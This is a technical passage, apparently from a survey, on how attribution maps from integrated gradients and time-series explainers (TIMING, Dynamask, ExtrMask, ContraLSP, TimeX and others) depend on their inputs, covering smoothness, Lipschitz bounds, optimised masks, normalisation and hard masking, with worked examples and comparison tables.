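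Montavon and colleagues require explanations to be continuous, meaning that nearly equivalent inputs should have nearly equivalent explanations. They measure violations by the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. Their example is max(x₁, x₂), for which gradient times input jumps from (x₁, 0) to (0, x₂) at x₁ = x₂. When they moved a handwritten "2" from left to right across the input of an image classifier, the output varied relatively little, but the gradient-based explanations changed sharply.

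They prefer layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backwards through the network, at each layer in proportion to the contributions of the units below. For positive inputs and their three-unit implementation of max(x₁, x₂), the rule gives x₁ a score of ½x₁ + ½max(0, x₁ − x₂), and x₂ the same expression with x₁ and x₂ swapped. Both scores are 0.5 at (1, 1), with no jump nearby. When x₁ is larger, the gradient of the first score is (1, −½), so the off-diagonal entry isn't zero either.

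Although this rule's scores are continuous, they depend on how the network is wired. The function x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) is also the maximum of the two inputs, but for a network built this way the same rule gives (0, 1) at (1, 1). Gradient-based methods avoid this dependence because they use only the function that the network computes.

### The Lipschitz theorem

Lundstrom and colleagues prove a two-part theorem about whether IG with a fixed baseline is Lipschitz in the input, meaning that the scores change by at most a fixed multiple (the Lipschitz constant) of the change in the input.

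The negative half states that IG may fail to be Lipschitz in the input if the model contains ReLU or max functions. The counterexample is F = max(x₂ − x₁, x₁ − x₂), the absolute difference of the two inputs, with a zero baseline. Consider the inputs (1, 1 + ε/2) and (1, 1 − ε/2), which are a distance ε apart. Along the path to the first input, x₂ is larger and the slope in x₁ is −1, so the score of x₁ is −1. Along the path to the second, x₁ is larger, and both the slope and the score are 1. (The paper's proof swaps the two signs, but only the gap matters.) The gap is 2 for every ε. With ε = 0.01, the score of x₁ changes 200 times as much as the input, and this ratio grows without bound as ε shrinks. The model's output is ε/2 at both inputs, so a user could not detect the change from the prediction.

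The positive half requires the model's gradient to be Lipschitz with some constant L. If the inputs lie in a box whose side in coordinate i runs from aᵢ to bᵢ, and the slope in xᵢ is never larger than M in size, then IGᵢ is Lipschitz with constant at most

M + ½|bᵢ − aᵢ|L

The two parts of the bound match the two terms of the IG Jacobian. M limits the average slope in the first term. In the second term, the slope at path point α changes by at most αL times the size of the input's move. Averaging α from 0 to 1 gives the factor of ½, and the distance from the baseline is at most |bᵢ − aᵢ|.

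For the product x₁x₂ with inputs between 0 and 3, M is 3 and L is 1, so the bound is 4.5. The score x₁x₂/2 is steepest at (3, 3), where its gradient has length about 2.1, so the bound is roughly twice the actual maximum.

A kink does not always prevent IG scores from being Lipschitz. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a kink, but its IG scores with a zero baseline are Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs. The unit's input z starts at −1 and must reach 0 before the path can cross the kink, so |Δz| is at least 1 for any path that crosses, and the crossing term stays bounded. For a single unit, the problem can arise when the kink passes through the baseline or very near it. In a network without biases, every kink passes through a zero baseline.

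### Replacing ReLU by softplus

The most common way to obtain a usable derivative is to swap the activation after training. Dombrowski and colleagues needed one because they used gradient descent to push explanations towards a target, and for saliency the gradient of their objective contains the second derivative of ReLU, which is zero. They replaced ReLU by

softplus_β(z) = log(1 + e^(βz)) / β

during the search and then tested the result on the original network. Here β sets the sharpness of the bend, and the second derivative at z = 0 is β/4. *Explaining Explanations* stresses that the swap needs no retraining.

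For IG, softplus restores the term that automatic differentiation loses. With the activation swapped in the first example, the scores at (1, 1) are still (0.5, 0.5), and the first row of the Jacobian is

(½ + ¼ tanh(β/2), ¼ tanh(β/2))

For β = 10 this is (0.75, 0.25) to three decimal places. For β = 1 it is about (0.62, 0.12), because the bend then extends beyond both ends of the path.

Saliency has no such value to converge to. At (1, 1), the derivative of signed saliency is 0.2 for β = 1 and 0.0005 for β = 10, and it approaches the true value of zero as β increases. At (0.5, 0.5), on the kink, it is β/4, which grows without limit. An attribution gradient reported for saliency on a softplus copy therefore depends largely on the choice of β.

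A very large β causes a numerical problem for IG as well. With β = 1,000, the bend is so narrow that a fixed-step sum either hits it or misses it. In the first example, one of 50 path points lands exactly on the kink, and the off-diagonal entry comes out as 2.5, ten times too large. With 51 points, none lands close enough to the kink, and the entry is practically 0. *Explaining Explanations* proves for a one-layer network that the number of points needed to approximate its interaction scores grows at most with the square of β.

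Softplus also turns the jump in the second example into a steep slope. For softplus_β(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, the theorem of Lundstrom and colleagues bounds the Lipschitz constant of the first score by 1 + β/4, which is 3.5 for β = 10 and 251 for β = 1,000. The bound holds for every β, but it grows with β, so it becomes useless as the softplus copy approaches the ReLU network that the user runs.

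### Averaging over Gaussian noise

SmoothGrad instead leaves the network unchanged, adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, and averages the gradients. Torop and colleagues use the fact that this average is the gradient of a smooth function, the network's output averaged over the same noise. For a single ReLU unit without a bias, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the softplus gradient equals the ReLU gradient averaged over nearly Gaussian noise. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, but the two methods produce similar-looking maps there.

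The derivative of SmoothGrad is the Hessian of the averaged output, which Torop and colleagues call SmoothHess. Averaging the network's own Hessians over the noise can't produce it, since nearly every one of them is zero and so is their mean. Instead they extend Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables. For noise with the same variance σ² in every coordinate, and no correlation between coordinates, it becomes

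SmoothHess = average of δ ∇F(x + δ)ᵀ / σ²

The right-hand side contains only first derivatives and measures whether the slope in one coordinate tends to be higher when the noise increases another coordinate. For ReLU(z) at z = 0 and σ = 1, the slope is 1 when the noise is +1 and 0 when it is −1, so the average product of noise and slope over these two values is ½(1 × 1 − 1 × 0) = 0.5. Over all Gaussian noise values, the average is the exact second derivative of the averaged ReLU at that point, about 0.40.

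The noise level σ determines which kinks affect SmoothHess. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), every entry of SmoothHess is about 0.21 with σ = 0.5, and practically zero with σ = 0.1 because the noise almost never reaches the kink.

The same approach works for a whole attribution map. Averaging δⱼAᵢ(x + δ)/σ² gives the derivative of the noise-averaged score Aᵢ with respect to xⱼ, using only the scores. It also works where the scores jump. For the IG map of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) with σ = 0.1, the first row of the smoothed Jacobian is about (3.3, −2.8), whereas the first row of the unsmoothed Jacobian is (1, 0) on one side of the line x₁ = x₂ and (0, 0) on the other.

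Torop and colleagues found that smoothed second derivatives describe real networks better than gradients alone. They used each method to predict a network's output at random points around an image and measured the mean squared error. For the logits of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and points within a distance of 0.25, the error was 0.30 with the plain gradient, 0.013 with SmoothGrad, 0.0021 with the softplus gradient and Hessian, and 0.00098 with SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together. SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together had the lowest error in all 18 settings, although the researchers tried over a hundred values of β for softplus and only three noise levels. Their lead over softplus was small on simpler images, so most of the gain comes from having a second derivative at all.

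They also applied the method to a convolutional network that takes a time series, the breathing curve from a lung test, and predicts how much air the patient exhales in one second. In a recording with an early cough, the first half second interacted most strongly with the part of the curve that the cough flattened. A network with narrower convolutions showed interactions only between nearby times, while one with wider convolutions showed long-range ones. This comparison uses one recording, but it suggests that a network's architecture alone can make many off-diagonal entries close to zero.

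The computing resources the method needs grow with the square of the number of coordinates. They are substantial for the large photographs of ImageNet, where the matrix has around 10¹⁰ entries. The number of noise samples that the paper's guarantee requires also grows roughly in proportion to the number of coordinates, and with the inverse square of the permitted error.

### Networks with GELU or SiLU

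Many newer networks use GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both are close to ReLU when z is far from 0, but they are smooth, with second derivatives at z = 0 of about 0.8 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU.

The main experiments of Myana and colleagues use six image networks. Two use GELU, two use SiLU, ResNet101 is piecewise linear, and MobileNetV4 mixes ReLU stages with smooth ones. The paper calls smooth activations the design norm in modern architectures, but it offers no survey, and its examples are all image classifiers. To extend its stability theorem to the ReLU networks, the paper averages over Gaussian noise, which makes the gradient Lipschitz with a constant proportional to 1/σ. Its attribution method improved measured stability as much on the ReLU-based networks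 as on the smooth ones.

In a smooth network, the Hessian exists everywhere, the positive half of the Lipschitz theorem applies on any bounded box, and automatic differentiation of IG converges to the right Jacobian as the number of path points grows. But a GELU network can still have arbitrarily sharp bends. For example, a unit that multiplies its input by 100, applies GELU and divides by 100 has a second derivative of about 80 at z = 0. A sum over 50 path points can miss that bend as easily as a kink, so it is worth comparing the column sums of the Jacobian with the model's gradient in smooth networks too.

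## How do time series explainers depend on the input?

Integrated gradients (IG) applies to a time series without change, but most explainers designed for time series work differently. Some compare the model's outputs before and after replacing a value, some solve an optimisation problem for each series, and others train a second network to produce the scores. All of them make the map A(X) non-linear in the series X, some even when the model is linear.

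### Integrated gradients with some segments kept

With a zero baseline, IG shrinks the whole series at once. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, object that this preserves the relations between neighbouring values, so IG doesn't measure how the model's output changes when those relations break. The shrunken series may also be unlike anything in the training data. Their method, TIMING, shrinks only some segments and leaves the other values unchanged.

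A binary mask M has a 1 for each cell to shrink and a 0 for each cell to keep. For one mask, the score of cell i is

xᵢMᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (αM⊙x + (1 − M)⊙x) dα

where ⊙ multiplies two tables cell by cell. TIMING averages this score over random masks that shrink cell i. By default, each mask combines 50 segments of 10 to 48 time steps. To save time, the program draws one new mask for each path point and doesn't compute a full integral for each mask.

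For example, take F = x₁x₂ at (2, 3). A mask that shrinks both values gives x₁ its IG score of 3. If the mask keeps x₂, the slope in x₁ is 3 along the whole path, and the score is 2 × 3 = 6. If half of the masks that shrink x₁ also shrink x₂, TIMING's score for x₁ is 4.5, and the score for x₂ is the same. The two scores add up to 9, but the output is 6. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that TIMING does not satisfy completeness. Without completeness, the column sums of its Jacobian, (4.5, 3) here, need not match the model's gradient, (3, 2), so they can't be used to check the software.

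The first row of TIMING's Jacobian is (2.25, 1.5), compared with (1.5, 1) for IG. The off-diagonal entry is larger for TIMING because changing a kept value moves every path point by the full amount, whereas in IG it moves the point at α by only α times that amount.

TIMING draws its binary masks independently of x, so they are constants in the derivative with respect to x and don't block the gradient. With fixed masks and a smooth model, automatic differentiation works as well as it does for IG. Redrawing the masks changes the scores slightly even when x stays the same, and this noise can be larger than a small finite difference.

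In ReLU networks, TIMING can have a kink term where IG has none. With a zero baseline, the IG score of x₁ for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1) is 2, and small changes in x₂ don't affect it. When TIMING keeps x₂ at 1 and shrinks only x₁, the path crosses the kink halfway. Averaging over the two kinds of mask (x₂ kept or shrunk) gives x₁ a score of x₁ − x₂/2 near this input. The exact gradient of that score is (1, −0.5), but automatic differentiation returns (0.75, 0).

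Temporal Saliency Rescaling (2020) adapts existing explainers to time series. It sets one time step to zero, recomputes the attribution map and adds up the absolute changes. If this total exceeds a threshold, the method multiplies it by the corresponding total for masking a channel. For IG on the function x₁x₂, with x₁ and x₂ as two time steps of one channel, both totals are |x₁x₂|, so each score is (x₁x₂)². Doubling both inputs multiplies these scores by 16, but multiplies the IG scores by 4. Any time step whose total is below the threshold gets a score of exactly zero, with zero gradient.

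### Scores from replacing observations

FIT and WinIT use the model's outputs, not its gradient. According to *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), FIT removes an observation by replacing it with a plausible value drawn from a generator, a model trained to fill in missing values from observed ones. The score measures how far the new prediction is from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two probability distributions.

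The KL divergence makes the score non-linear even in the prediction. If a replacement lowers the probability of a class from 0.8 to 0.6, the divergence is about 0.091. If it lowers it only to 0.7, the divergence is about 0.026, so half the shift gives little more than a quarter of the score. The divergence can't be negative, so if no replacement changes the prediction, the score of 0 is a minimum, and a smooth score has zero gradient there.

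Time order also makes some of a score's gradients exactly zero. FIT scores an observation by its effect on the prediction at the same time step. If the model reads the series in order, later values can't affect that prediction, so the score's gradient with respect to them is zero. In a recording with 100 time steps and 3 channels, the score of an observation at step 40 has zero gradient with respect to the 180 later values. WinIT also counts the effect on later predictions within a window. If its window extends to step 50, only the gradients with respect to the 150 values after that step are certain to be zero.

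Differentiating these scores requires only first derivatives of the model, so ReLU networks are less of a problem here than for IG. Suppose the score is the drop in output when we replace a value with 0. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 0.8), replacing x₁ lowers the output from 0.8 to 0. The gradient of this drop is (1, 1), and automatic differentiation computes it correctly. For FIT and WinIT, the software must also differentiate through the generator while holding the generator's random noise fixed.

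ShapeX, a method from 2025, replaces whole segments. It learns shapelets, which are short characteristic patterns, and divides the series into segments based on where it finds them. Each segment's score is its Shapley value, the average change in the model's output when the segment is added to a random selection of the others. While the segment boundaries stay fixed, the score is a weighted sum of model outputs, so its gradient again requires only first derivatives. But the boundaries fall on whole time steps, so they can only move in jumps, which can make the scores jump too.

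### Masks optimised for each series

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) presents Dynamask, which fits a soft mask to one series at a time. The mask blends each value with an average of its neighbours in time, or blurs it. An optimiser searches for a mask that preserves the model's prediction while keeping only a chosen fraction of the cells. The final mask is the attribution map A(X). A(X) is therefore the solution of a minimisation problem that contains X, and it usually has no explicit formula.

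In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) argues that a local average is a poor replacement when patterns repeat over long periods. If a series has regular spikes, averaging one away changes the input a lot, and the spike may wrongly look important. His method, ExtrMask, trains a recurrent network together with the mask to produce the replacement values, which could include another spike. It also penalises the sum of the mask entries.

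In the simplest case there is one input x, the model is F(x) = x and the replacement value is 0. The masked input is mx, and the loss is half the squared error plus a sparsity penalty:

½(1 − m)²x² + m, with m between 0 and 1

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives m = 1 − 1/x². At x = 2, the mask is 0.75 and its slope in x is 2/x³ = 0.25. At x = 0.5, the formula gives −3, which is outside the permitted range, so the best mask is exactly 0 and its slope is 0. ExtrMask would also learn the replacement value r and penalise its size, but adding |r| to the loss gives r = 0 and the same mask.

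The model here is linear and its IG score with a zero baseline is x, but the mask is a non-linear function of x with a kink at x = 1. When a model is affine, its IG scores are affine in the input, but an optimised mask may not be, because the loss squares the error and the mask multiplies the input.

### The derivative of a minimiser

One can differentiate an optimised mask without a formula for it. Write m*(x) for the mask that minimises the loss L(m, x). If every entry of m* lies strictly between 0 and 1, then ∂L/∂m is zero at the minimum, and it must stay zero as x changes. Differentiating this condition gives the implicit derivative

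∂m*/∂x = −(∂²L/∂m²)⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂m∂x

In the one-variable case at x = 2, the second derivative in m is x² = 4 and the mixed derivative is −2(1 − m)x = −1, so the formula gives ¼, as before.

The formula doesn't apply to an entry held at a bound. At x = 0.5 and m = 0, the derivative of the loss with respect to m is 1 − x² = 0.75. Raising m would increase the loss, and this remains true after any small change in x, so m stays at 0. For a mask with many entries, the formula applies only to the entries strictly between the bounds. Entries held at 0 or 1 have zero derivative with respect to the input.

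Most of ExtrMask's off-window gradients could vanish even though its mask is soft, contrary to Wang and colleagues' claim that such gradients don't vanish under a soft mask. A sparsity penalty like ExtrMask's holds a mask entry at exactly 0 whenever keeping a little of the value would reduce the error by less than it would increase the penalty. If most off-window values matter little to the model, the penalty could hold most off-window entries at 0.

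At x = 0.95 the mask is also 0 with zero slope, but raising x by 0.1 takes it past the kink and gives a mask of about 0.09. The same step from x = 0.5 does not change the mask.

A value whose own score is stuck at 0 can also affect other scores. Take F = x₁ + x₂ at (3, 0.2), with the same penalty on each mask entry. The best mask is about (0.956, 0). Small changes in either input leave the second score at 0, so its row of the Jacobian is zero. But the first score increases with x₂ at a rate of ⅓, compared with only about 0.05 for x₁, because a larger x₂ adds to the error and the best mask keeps more of x₁ to offset it. An attacker could therefore change the attribution inside a target window by altering values outside it whose own scores stay at 0.

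### Why Dynamask produces fewer exact zeros

Dynamask uses a different sparsity penalty. It sorts the mask entries, compares the largest ones with 1 and the rest with 0, and adds up the squared differences. For an entry that it compares with 0, the one-variable loss becomes ½(1 − m)²x² + λm², where λ is the weight of the penalty. The best mask is

m = x²/(x² + 2λ)

which is positive for every x except 0. A squared penalty costs almost nothing near m = 0, so even a slight benefit from keeping the value pushes the entry above 0. Crabbé and van der Schaar typically raise λ from 0.1 to 100 during the search. With λ = 100 and x = 0.5, the mask is about 0.001 and its slope is about 0.005. The gradient is close to zero but does not vanish.

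The optimiser also clips entries to the range from 0 to 1 after each step, so an entry can end at exactly 0, particularly where keeping some of the value would increase the error.

Dynamask's map can jump because the penalty depends on the ranking of the entries. Suppose F = x₁ + x₂ and the mask should keep half of the cells. At (2.01, 2) the best mask is close to (1, 0), and at (2, 2.01) it is close to (0, 1). The choice of how many cells to keep can also cause jumps. In an experiment with series of 600 cells, Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted masks of increasing size, in steps of 2% (12 cells), and chose the smallest one whose error was below a limit. A tiny change in the series can push the error over the limit and add about 12 cells to the explanation.

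### Clipped gates and other series

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, propose ContraLSP, which gives each cell a gate. When it produces the final map, the gate's value is

m = min(1, max(0, μσ(τ(x)μ)))

where σ is the sigmoid, μ is a number fitted to that cell and τ is a network that models trends in the series. With μ = 0.8 and τ(x) = 2, the gate is about 0.67. With a negative μ, it is exactly 0 whatever τ(x) is, so its derivative is 0 as long as μ remains negative. Between 0 and 1, the gate depends on x directly through τ and indirectly through μ, because the method fits μ to the series.

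ContraLSP also learns its replacement values by comparing series with one another, and fits the gates of all the series together, so the map for one patient can change when another patient's record changes. The attribution Jacobian for a single series leaves out this dependence.

On synthetic data, Liu and colleagues measured how close the masks are to binary, using an entropy that is zero when every entry is 0 or 1. The entropy was about 910 for ContraLSP, 6,900 for ExtrMask and 12,850 for Dynamask, so ContraLSP's entries were mostly near 0 or 1, where gradients are often zero. But they computed the entropy only over the cells that truly matter, so we can't tell from it how many off-window scores are exactly 0.

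### Getting the derivative from software

When the search ends, the program returns the mask as a table of numbers, usually without recording how those numbers depend on x. Automatic differentiation therefore returns no gradient, or a gradient of zero, whatever the true derivative is. To get the true derivative, a researcher could differentiate through every step of the search (typically 1,000 steps for Dynamask) or solve the implicit formula. For ExtrMask, the formula must include the weights of the replacement network. Different weights can produce the same replacements, so the matrix in the formula may have no inverse.

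Finite differences avoid these difficulties but are slow. In one experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar needed about 15.7 seconds to find the best mask for a series of 50 time steps and 50 channels. At that rate, changing each of the 2,500 values slightly in turn and refitting the mask each time would take about 11 hours.

### Masks from a trained network

*Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, by Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, presents TimeX, which trains a generator instead of running a new search for each series. The generator is a transformer that reads the series and returns an attribution score p between 0 and 1 for each cell. During training, TimeX draws a binary mask from these probabilities, applies it to the series and trains a copy of the explained model on the result. The copy learns to reproduce the original's predictions and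 the similarities the original finds between series.

The generator ends in a sigmoid, so the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the sigmoid's input. p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02 at p = 0.02. Low scores therefore change slowly, but the sigmoid makes their gradient exactly zero only through rounding. The training penalty is the KL divergence between p and a target probability r chosen by the user. It pushes p away from 0 more strongly as p approaches 0, whereas ExtrMask's penalty pushes towards 0 with constant strength.

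One backward pass through TimeX's generator gives the gradient of an attribution score p with respect to the input x. ReLU units in the generator don't prevent this, because the score is the generator's output, not its derivative. Thresholding and the straight-through estimator affect only the mask that TimeX passes to the copied model, not the computation of p from x.

After training, TimeX computes p without running the explained model. If an attacker changes the series and flips the prediction, the explanation changes only to the extent that the generator responds to the change. IG's Jacobian reflects the model's slopes and curvature along the path, while TimeX's reflects the generator's slopes at x, which could be small where the model is highly sensitive or large where it is not.

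*TimeX++* (2024) also uses a trained network. It produces altered series that contain the explanation, resemble the training data and keep the original label. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* extends TimeX++ to counterfactual explanations, which show how a series would have to change for the model to give a different answer. As with TimeX, the scores come from a trained network, so software can compute their gradient by the chain rule.

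### How normalisation couples the scores

Researchers often rescale a map before they display or compare it. To turn any explainer's scores R into a mask, Crabbé and van der Schaar subtract the smallest score and divide by the range:

Mᵢ = (Rᵢ − r_min)/(r_max − r_min)

The derivative of a rescaled score then contains the derivatives of the two extreme scores:

∂Mᵢ/∂xⱼ = (∂Rᵢ/∂xⱼ − (1 − Mᵢ)∂r_min/∂xⱼ − Mᵢ∂r_max/∂xⱼ)/(r_max − r_min)

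For F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ at (1, 3, 5), the IG scores with a zero baseline are also (1, 3, 5), and each depends only on its own input. Rescaling sets the smallest score to 0 and the largest to 1, which gives (0, 0.5, 1). If x₃ rises to 9, the rescaled scores become (0, 0.25, 1). The score of x₂ halves although x₂ and its raw score are unchanged, and the score of x₃ stays at 1 although its raw score has nearly doubled. Rescaling therefore makes x₂'s score depend on x₃ and gives the two extreme scores zero gradient.

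With this rule, a score depends only on inputs that affect its own raw value or one of the extremes. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores over all time steps instead makes every score depend on every input that affects any score. In the same example, the scores become (1/9, 3/9, 5/9), and the score of x₂ now falls when either of the other inputs rises. A softmax across time steps has the same effect.

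Min-max normalisation can change a score even when its raw value stays at 0. It turns the raw map (−1, 0, 3) into (0, 0.25, 1), and if the largest raw score rises to 4, the middle normalised score falls to 0.2. Dividing by the sum of absolute scores instead keeps a raw zero at zero. Whether an off-window gradient vanishes can therefore depend on how the researcher rescales the map.

### How the methods compare

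Jang and colleagues compared TIMING with 13 other explainers on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records. The model being explained is a single-layer recurrent network that predicts whether a patient will die. For each explainer, they set the highest-ranked cells to zero, and they repeated the experiment over five cross-validation splits.

The usual test removes many cells at once, so opposite effects can cancel. If removing one cell raises the probability of death from 0.5 to 0.7 and removing the next lowers it back to 0.5, the test shows no change. The new measure, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes one cell at a time and adds up the absolute changes in both class probabilities. In this example, CPD is 0.8.

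| Explainer | CPD after removing 50 cells (higher is better) | Predictions unchanged after masking 20% of the data (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 97.5% |
| IG | 0.342 | 97.4% |
| ExtrMask | 0.204 | 93.2% |
| TimeX | 0.064 | 97.4% |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 97.4% |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 98.7% |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 98.9% |
| FIT | 0.015 | 99.1% |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 92.1% |

ContraLSP has the lowest CPD of all 14 explainers but does best on the older measure. Jang and colleagues attribute this kind of result to the way masking methods tend to give zero importance to cells that count against the prediction. If so, many influential cells may be at the lower bound, where their attribution gradients also vanish.

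TIMING's lead over IG on these records is only slightly larger than the standard error of 0.021. The lead is much clearer on industrial boiler data, where the CPD with 10% masking is 1.578 for TIMING and 0.752 for IG. But the CPD comes from the TIMING paper, which notes that an explainer could inflate its score by alternating between cells with positive and negative effects. On synthetic data where the relevant cells are known, TIMING scores 0.43 on a measure of recall for those cells, while ContraLSP scores 0.85. IG is still a strong choice for identifying which cells influence the model, though not necessarily for recovering the pattern that generated the labels.

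*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* is more critical of gradient-based methods. In one of its tests, the second value of every series is a fixed multiple of the first, x₂ = δx₁, so the models βx₂ and βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁) agree on all the data. IG nevertheless gives x₁ a global score of 0 for the first model and 0.20 for the second, which the paper counts as a failure. But the models differ on perturbed inputs, since raising x₁ alone by 0.1 changes the second model's output by −0.1γδ and doesn't affect the first. An attacker can make such a change, so a study of attacks needs explanations that respond to it.

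### Derivatives by method

The entries below are for raw scores, before any normalisation. For FIT and WinIT, they assume a model that reads the series in order.

| Method | Form of non-linearity | Exact derivative | Derivative available to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | Value times average slope over random segment masks | Exists for smooth models | Accurate for smooth models with fixed masks and enough path points; misses kinks in ReLU networks |
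| Temporal Saliency Rescaling | Product of absolute changes in another explainer's map | Zero below the threshold; otherwise depends on the other explainer | Only as accurate as the other explainer's derivative |
| FIT | KL divergence after replacing a value | Zero for later time steps; otherwise needs first derivatives of the model and generator | Backward pass with fixed noise |
| WinIT | Change in predictions over a window | Zero for time steps after the window | Backward pass with fixed noise |
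| ShapeX | Weighted model outputs with segments replaced | Exists while segment boundaries stay fixed | Backward pass with fixed boundaries; misses jumps |
| Dynamask | Minimiser with a squared penalty on sorted entries | Implicit formula; zero for entries held at a bound; jumps when the ranking or the number of kept cells changes | None from the returned mask; requires the implicit formula, differentiation through the search or refitting |
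| ExtrMask | Minimiser with a penalty on the sum of entries | Implicit formula; zero for entries held at a bound | As for Dynamask, with the replacement network included |
| ContraLSP | Clipped gate, fitted together with other series | Zero where the clip holds the gate at 0 or 1; otherwise through τ and μ | Backward pass through τ; misses the refitting of μ |
| TimeX | Sigmoid output of a trained network | p(1 − p) times the gradient of the sigmoid's input | One backward pass through the generator |
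| TimeX++ | Output of a trained network | Chain rule through the network | One backward pass through the network |

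## When does hard masking remove the gradient?

Wang and colleagues claim that attribution gradients rarely vanish off-window, except in explainers that apply a hard mask there. Whether such a mask removes the gradient depends on what it multiplies and on whether it changes with the input. A mask fixed in advance keeps some scores at zero for every input. A mask computed from the input has zero gradient almost everywhere, but a small change in the input can still switch its entries on or off. Some explainers use a hard mask only in training and report smooth scores.

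The attacker's reference explanation is also a mask of zeros and ones. It is a constant in the attacker's loss, so it does not affect the derivatives of the explainer's scores.

### Masks fixed in advance

The simplest hard mask multiplies the finished attribution map by constants. For F = x₁x₂ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, the integrated gradients (IG) scores are (3, 3) and both rows of the map's Jacobian are (1.5, 1). The mask (1, 0) changes the scores to (3, 0). The second score is now 0 at every input, so its row of the Jacobian is zero. The first row is still (1.5, 1), so raising x₂ from 3 to 3.1 raises the score of x₁ to 3.1, even though the masked score of x₂ is 0.

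A fixed mask on the model's input has a stronger effect. Suppose the mask replaces x₂ with the constant 1 before the model receives it. The output is then x₁, and the IG scores at (2, 3) are (2, 0). The row and column for x₂ are both zero, because the score of x₂ is always 0 and x₂ doesn't affect the score of x₁. The classifier's loss doesn't depend on x₂, so a dense sign step leaves x₂ unchanged, since software usually sets the sign of 0 to 0. An explainer that reads the original series, as TimeX's generator does, could still give x₂ a score that varies.

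A mask can be fixed in advance only if someone knows which cells don't matter without seeing the series. This is possible for padding or a disconnected sensor. In a heart trace, the relevant part of a beat falls at different time steps in different recordings, so a useful window has to depend on the input.

A fixed mask on the map can also help an attacker. If it keeps only the cells in the attacker's target window, the explanation can't highlight anything outside that window, and the attacker can concentrate on changing the label.

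### Threshold and top-k rules

A threshold rule marks every score above some value, and a top-k rule marks the k highest scores. Both produce a map of zeros and ones that depends on the input.

Suppose F = x₁ + x₂ with a zero baseline, so that the IG scores equal the inputs, and a binary map marks only the highest score. At (0.410, 0.400) the map is (1, 0). Changing either input by 0.001 doesn't affect the map, so its gradient is zero. At (0.404, 0.406) the map is (0, 1), and its gradient is also zero. Each input differs by only 0.006 between the two points and F is 0.810 at both, but both entries of the map have changed.

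When the gradient of a binary map is zero at an input, the map is constant in some neighbourhood of that input. This neighbourhood may be very small, so a zero gradient does not guarantee that the map is stable.

The margin at the cut determines how far the scores can move before the map changes. Let s be the lowest score that the top-k rule keeps and t the highest score that it drops. If no score moves by more than h, the kept score falls to s − h at worst and the dropped one rises to t + h at most. The set of marked cells can therefore change only if

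s − t ≤ 2h

In the example, the gap is 0.010 and h is 0.006, so a change is possible. If neither score could move by more than 0.004, the map could not change. With a fixed threshold, only the score can move, so an entry can change only if its score lies within h of the threshold.

h depends on the gradients of the raw scores, before the rule is applied. To first order, changing every input by at most ε moves a score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of its gradient. If a score has 300 gradient entries of size 0.001 and ε is 0.1, it can move by up to 0.03. Two such scores can swap order if they are up to 0.06 apart.

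In a long series, scores near the cut can be very close together. PAM, a set of recordings of human activity, has 600 time steps and 17 channels, or 10,200 cells. If their scores were evenly spread between 0 and 1, neighbouring scores would be about 0.0001 apart. The margin rule would then guarantee an unchanged top-10% map only if no score moved by more than about 0.00005. But even if the scores moved by up to 0.001, at most 10 of the 1,020 marked cells could drop out, because the others are too far from the cut. Complete reversals like the one in the top-1 example are a risk mainly when k is small or many scores are nearly equal.

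A binary top-k map also limits how much attribution can fall outside the window. It contains exactly k ones, so with k = 10 that total is at most 10, however long the series is.

Some rules keep the values of the selected scores and set only the rest to zero. The selected scores then have their ordinary gradients, and a score jumps from 0 to its full value when it is newly selected.

An attacker who can compute the raw scores doesn't need the gradient of the binary map. In the example, the gap between the scores is x₁ − x₂, with gradient (1, −1). Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by slightly more than 0.005 each reverses the ranking.

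### Random gates

Explainers that learn a mask often treat each mask entry as a random gate, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The gate can be drawn by picking a random number u between 0 and 1 and setting the gate to 1 if u is below p. With u fixed, the gate's derivative with respect to p is zero everywhere except at p = u, where it is undefined. If p rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the gate changes in 1% of draws, and in those it jumps from 0 to 1. The average over all draws equals p, so it rises smoothly by 0.01.

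Training needs a derivative for each draw, so researchers replace the gate with a smooth approximation. For a binary gate, this is known as the Concrete, relaxed Bernoulli or Gumbel–Sigmoid distribution:

z = σ((log(p/(1 − p)) + g)/τ)

Here σ is the sigmoid, g is noise drawn from a logistic distribution, and the temperature τ controls how close z is to 0 or 1. The probability that z exceeds ½ is exactly p at every temperature.

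With p = 0.6 and g = 0, z is about 0.69 at τ = 0.5, and its derivative with respect to log(p/(1 − p)) is about 0.43. At τ = 0.05, z is 0.9997 and the derivative falls to 0.006. The average derivative over all draws still approaches p(1 − p) = 0.24 as τ goes to zero, because a few draws land near the switching point, where the derivative is as high as 1/(4τ), or 5 at τ = 0.05. A single draw can therefore have almost no gradient while the gate probability is still sensitive to the input.

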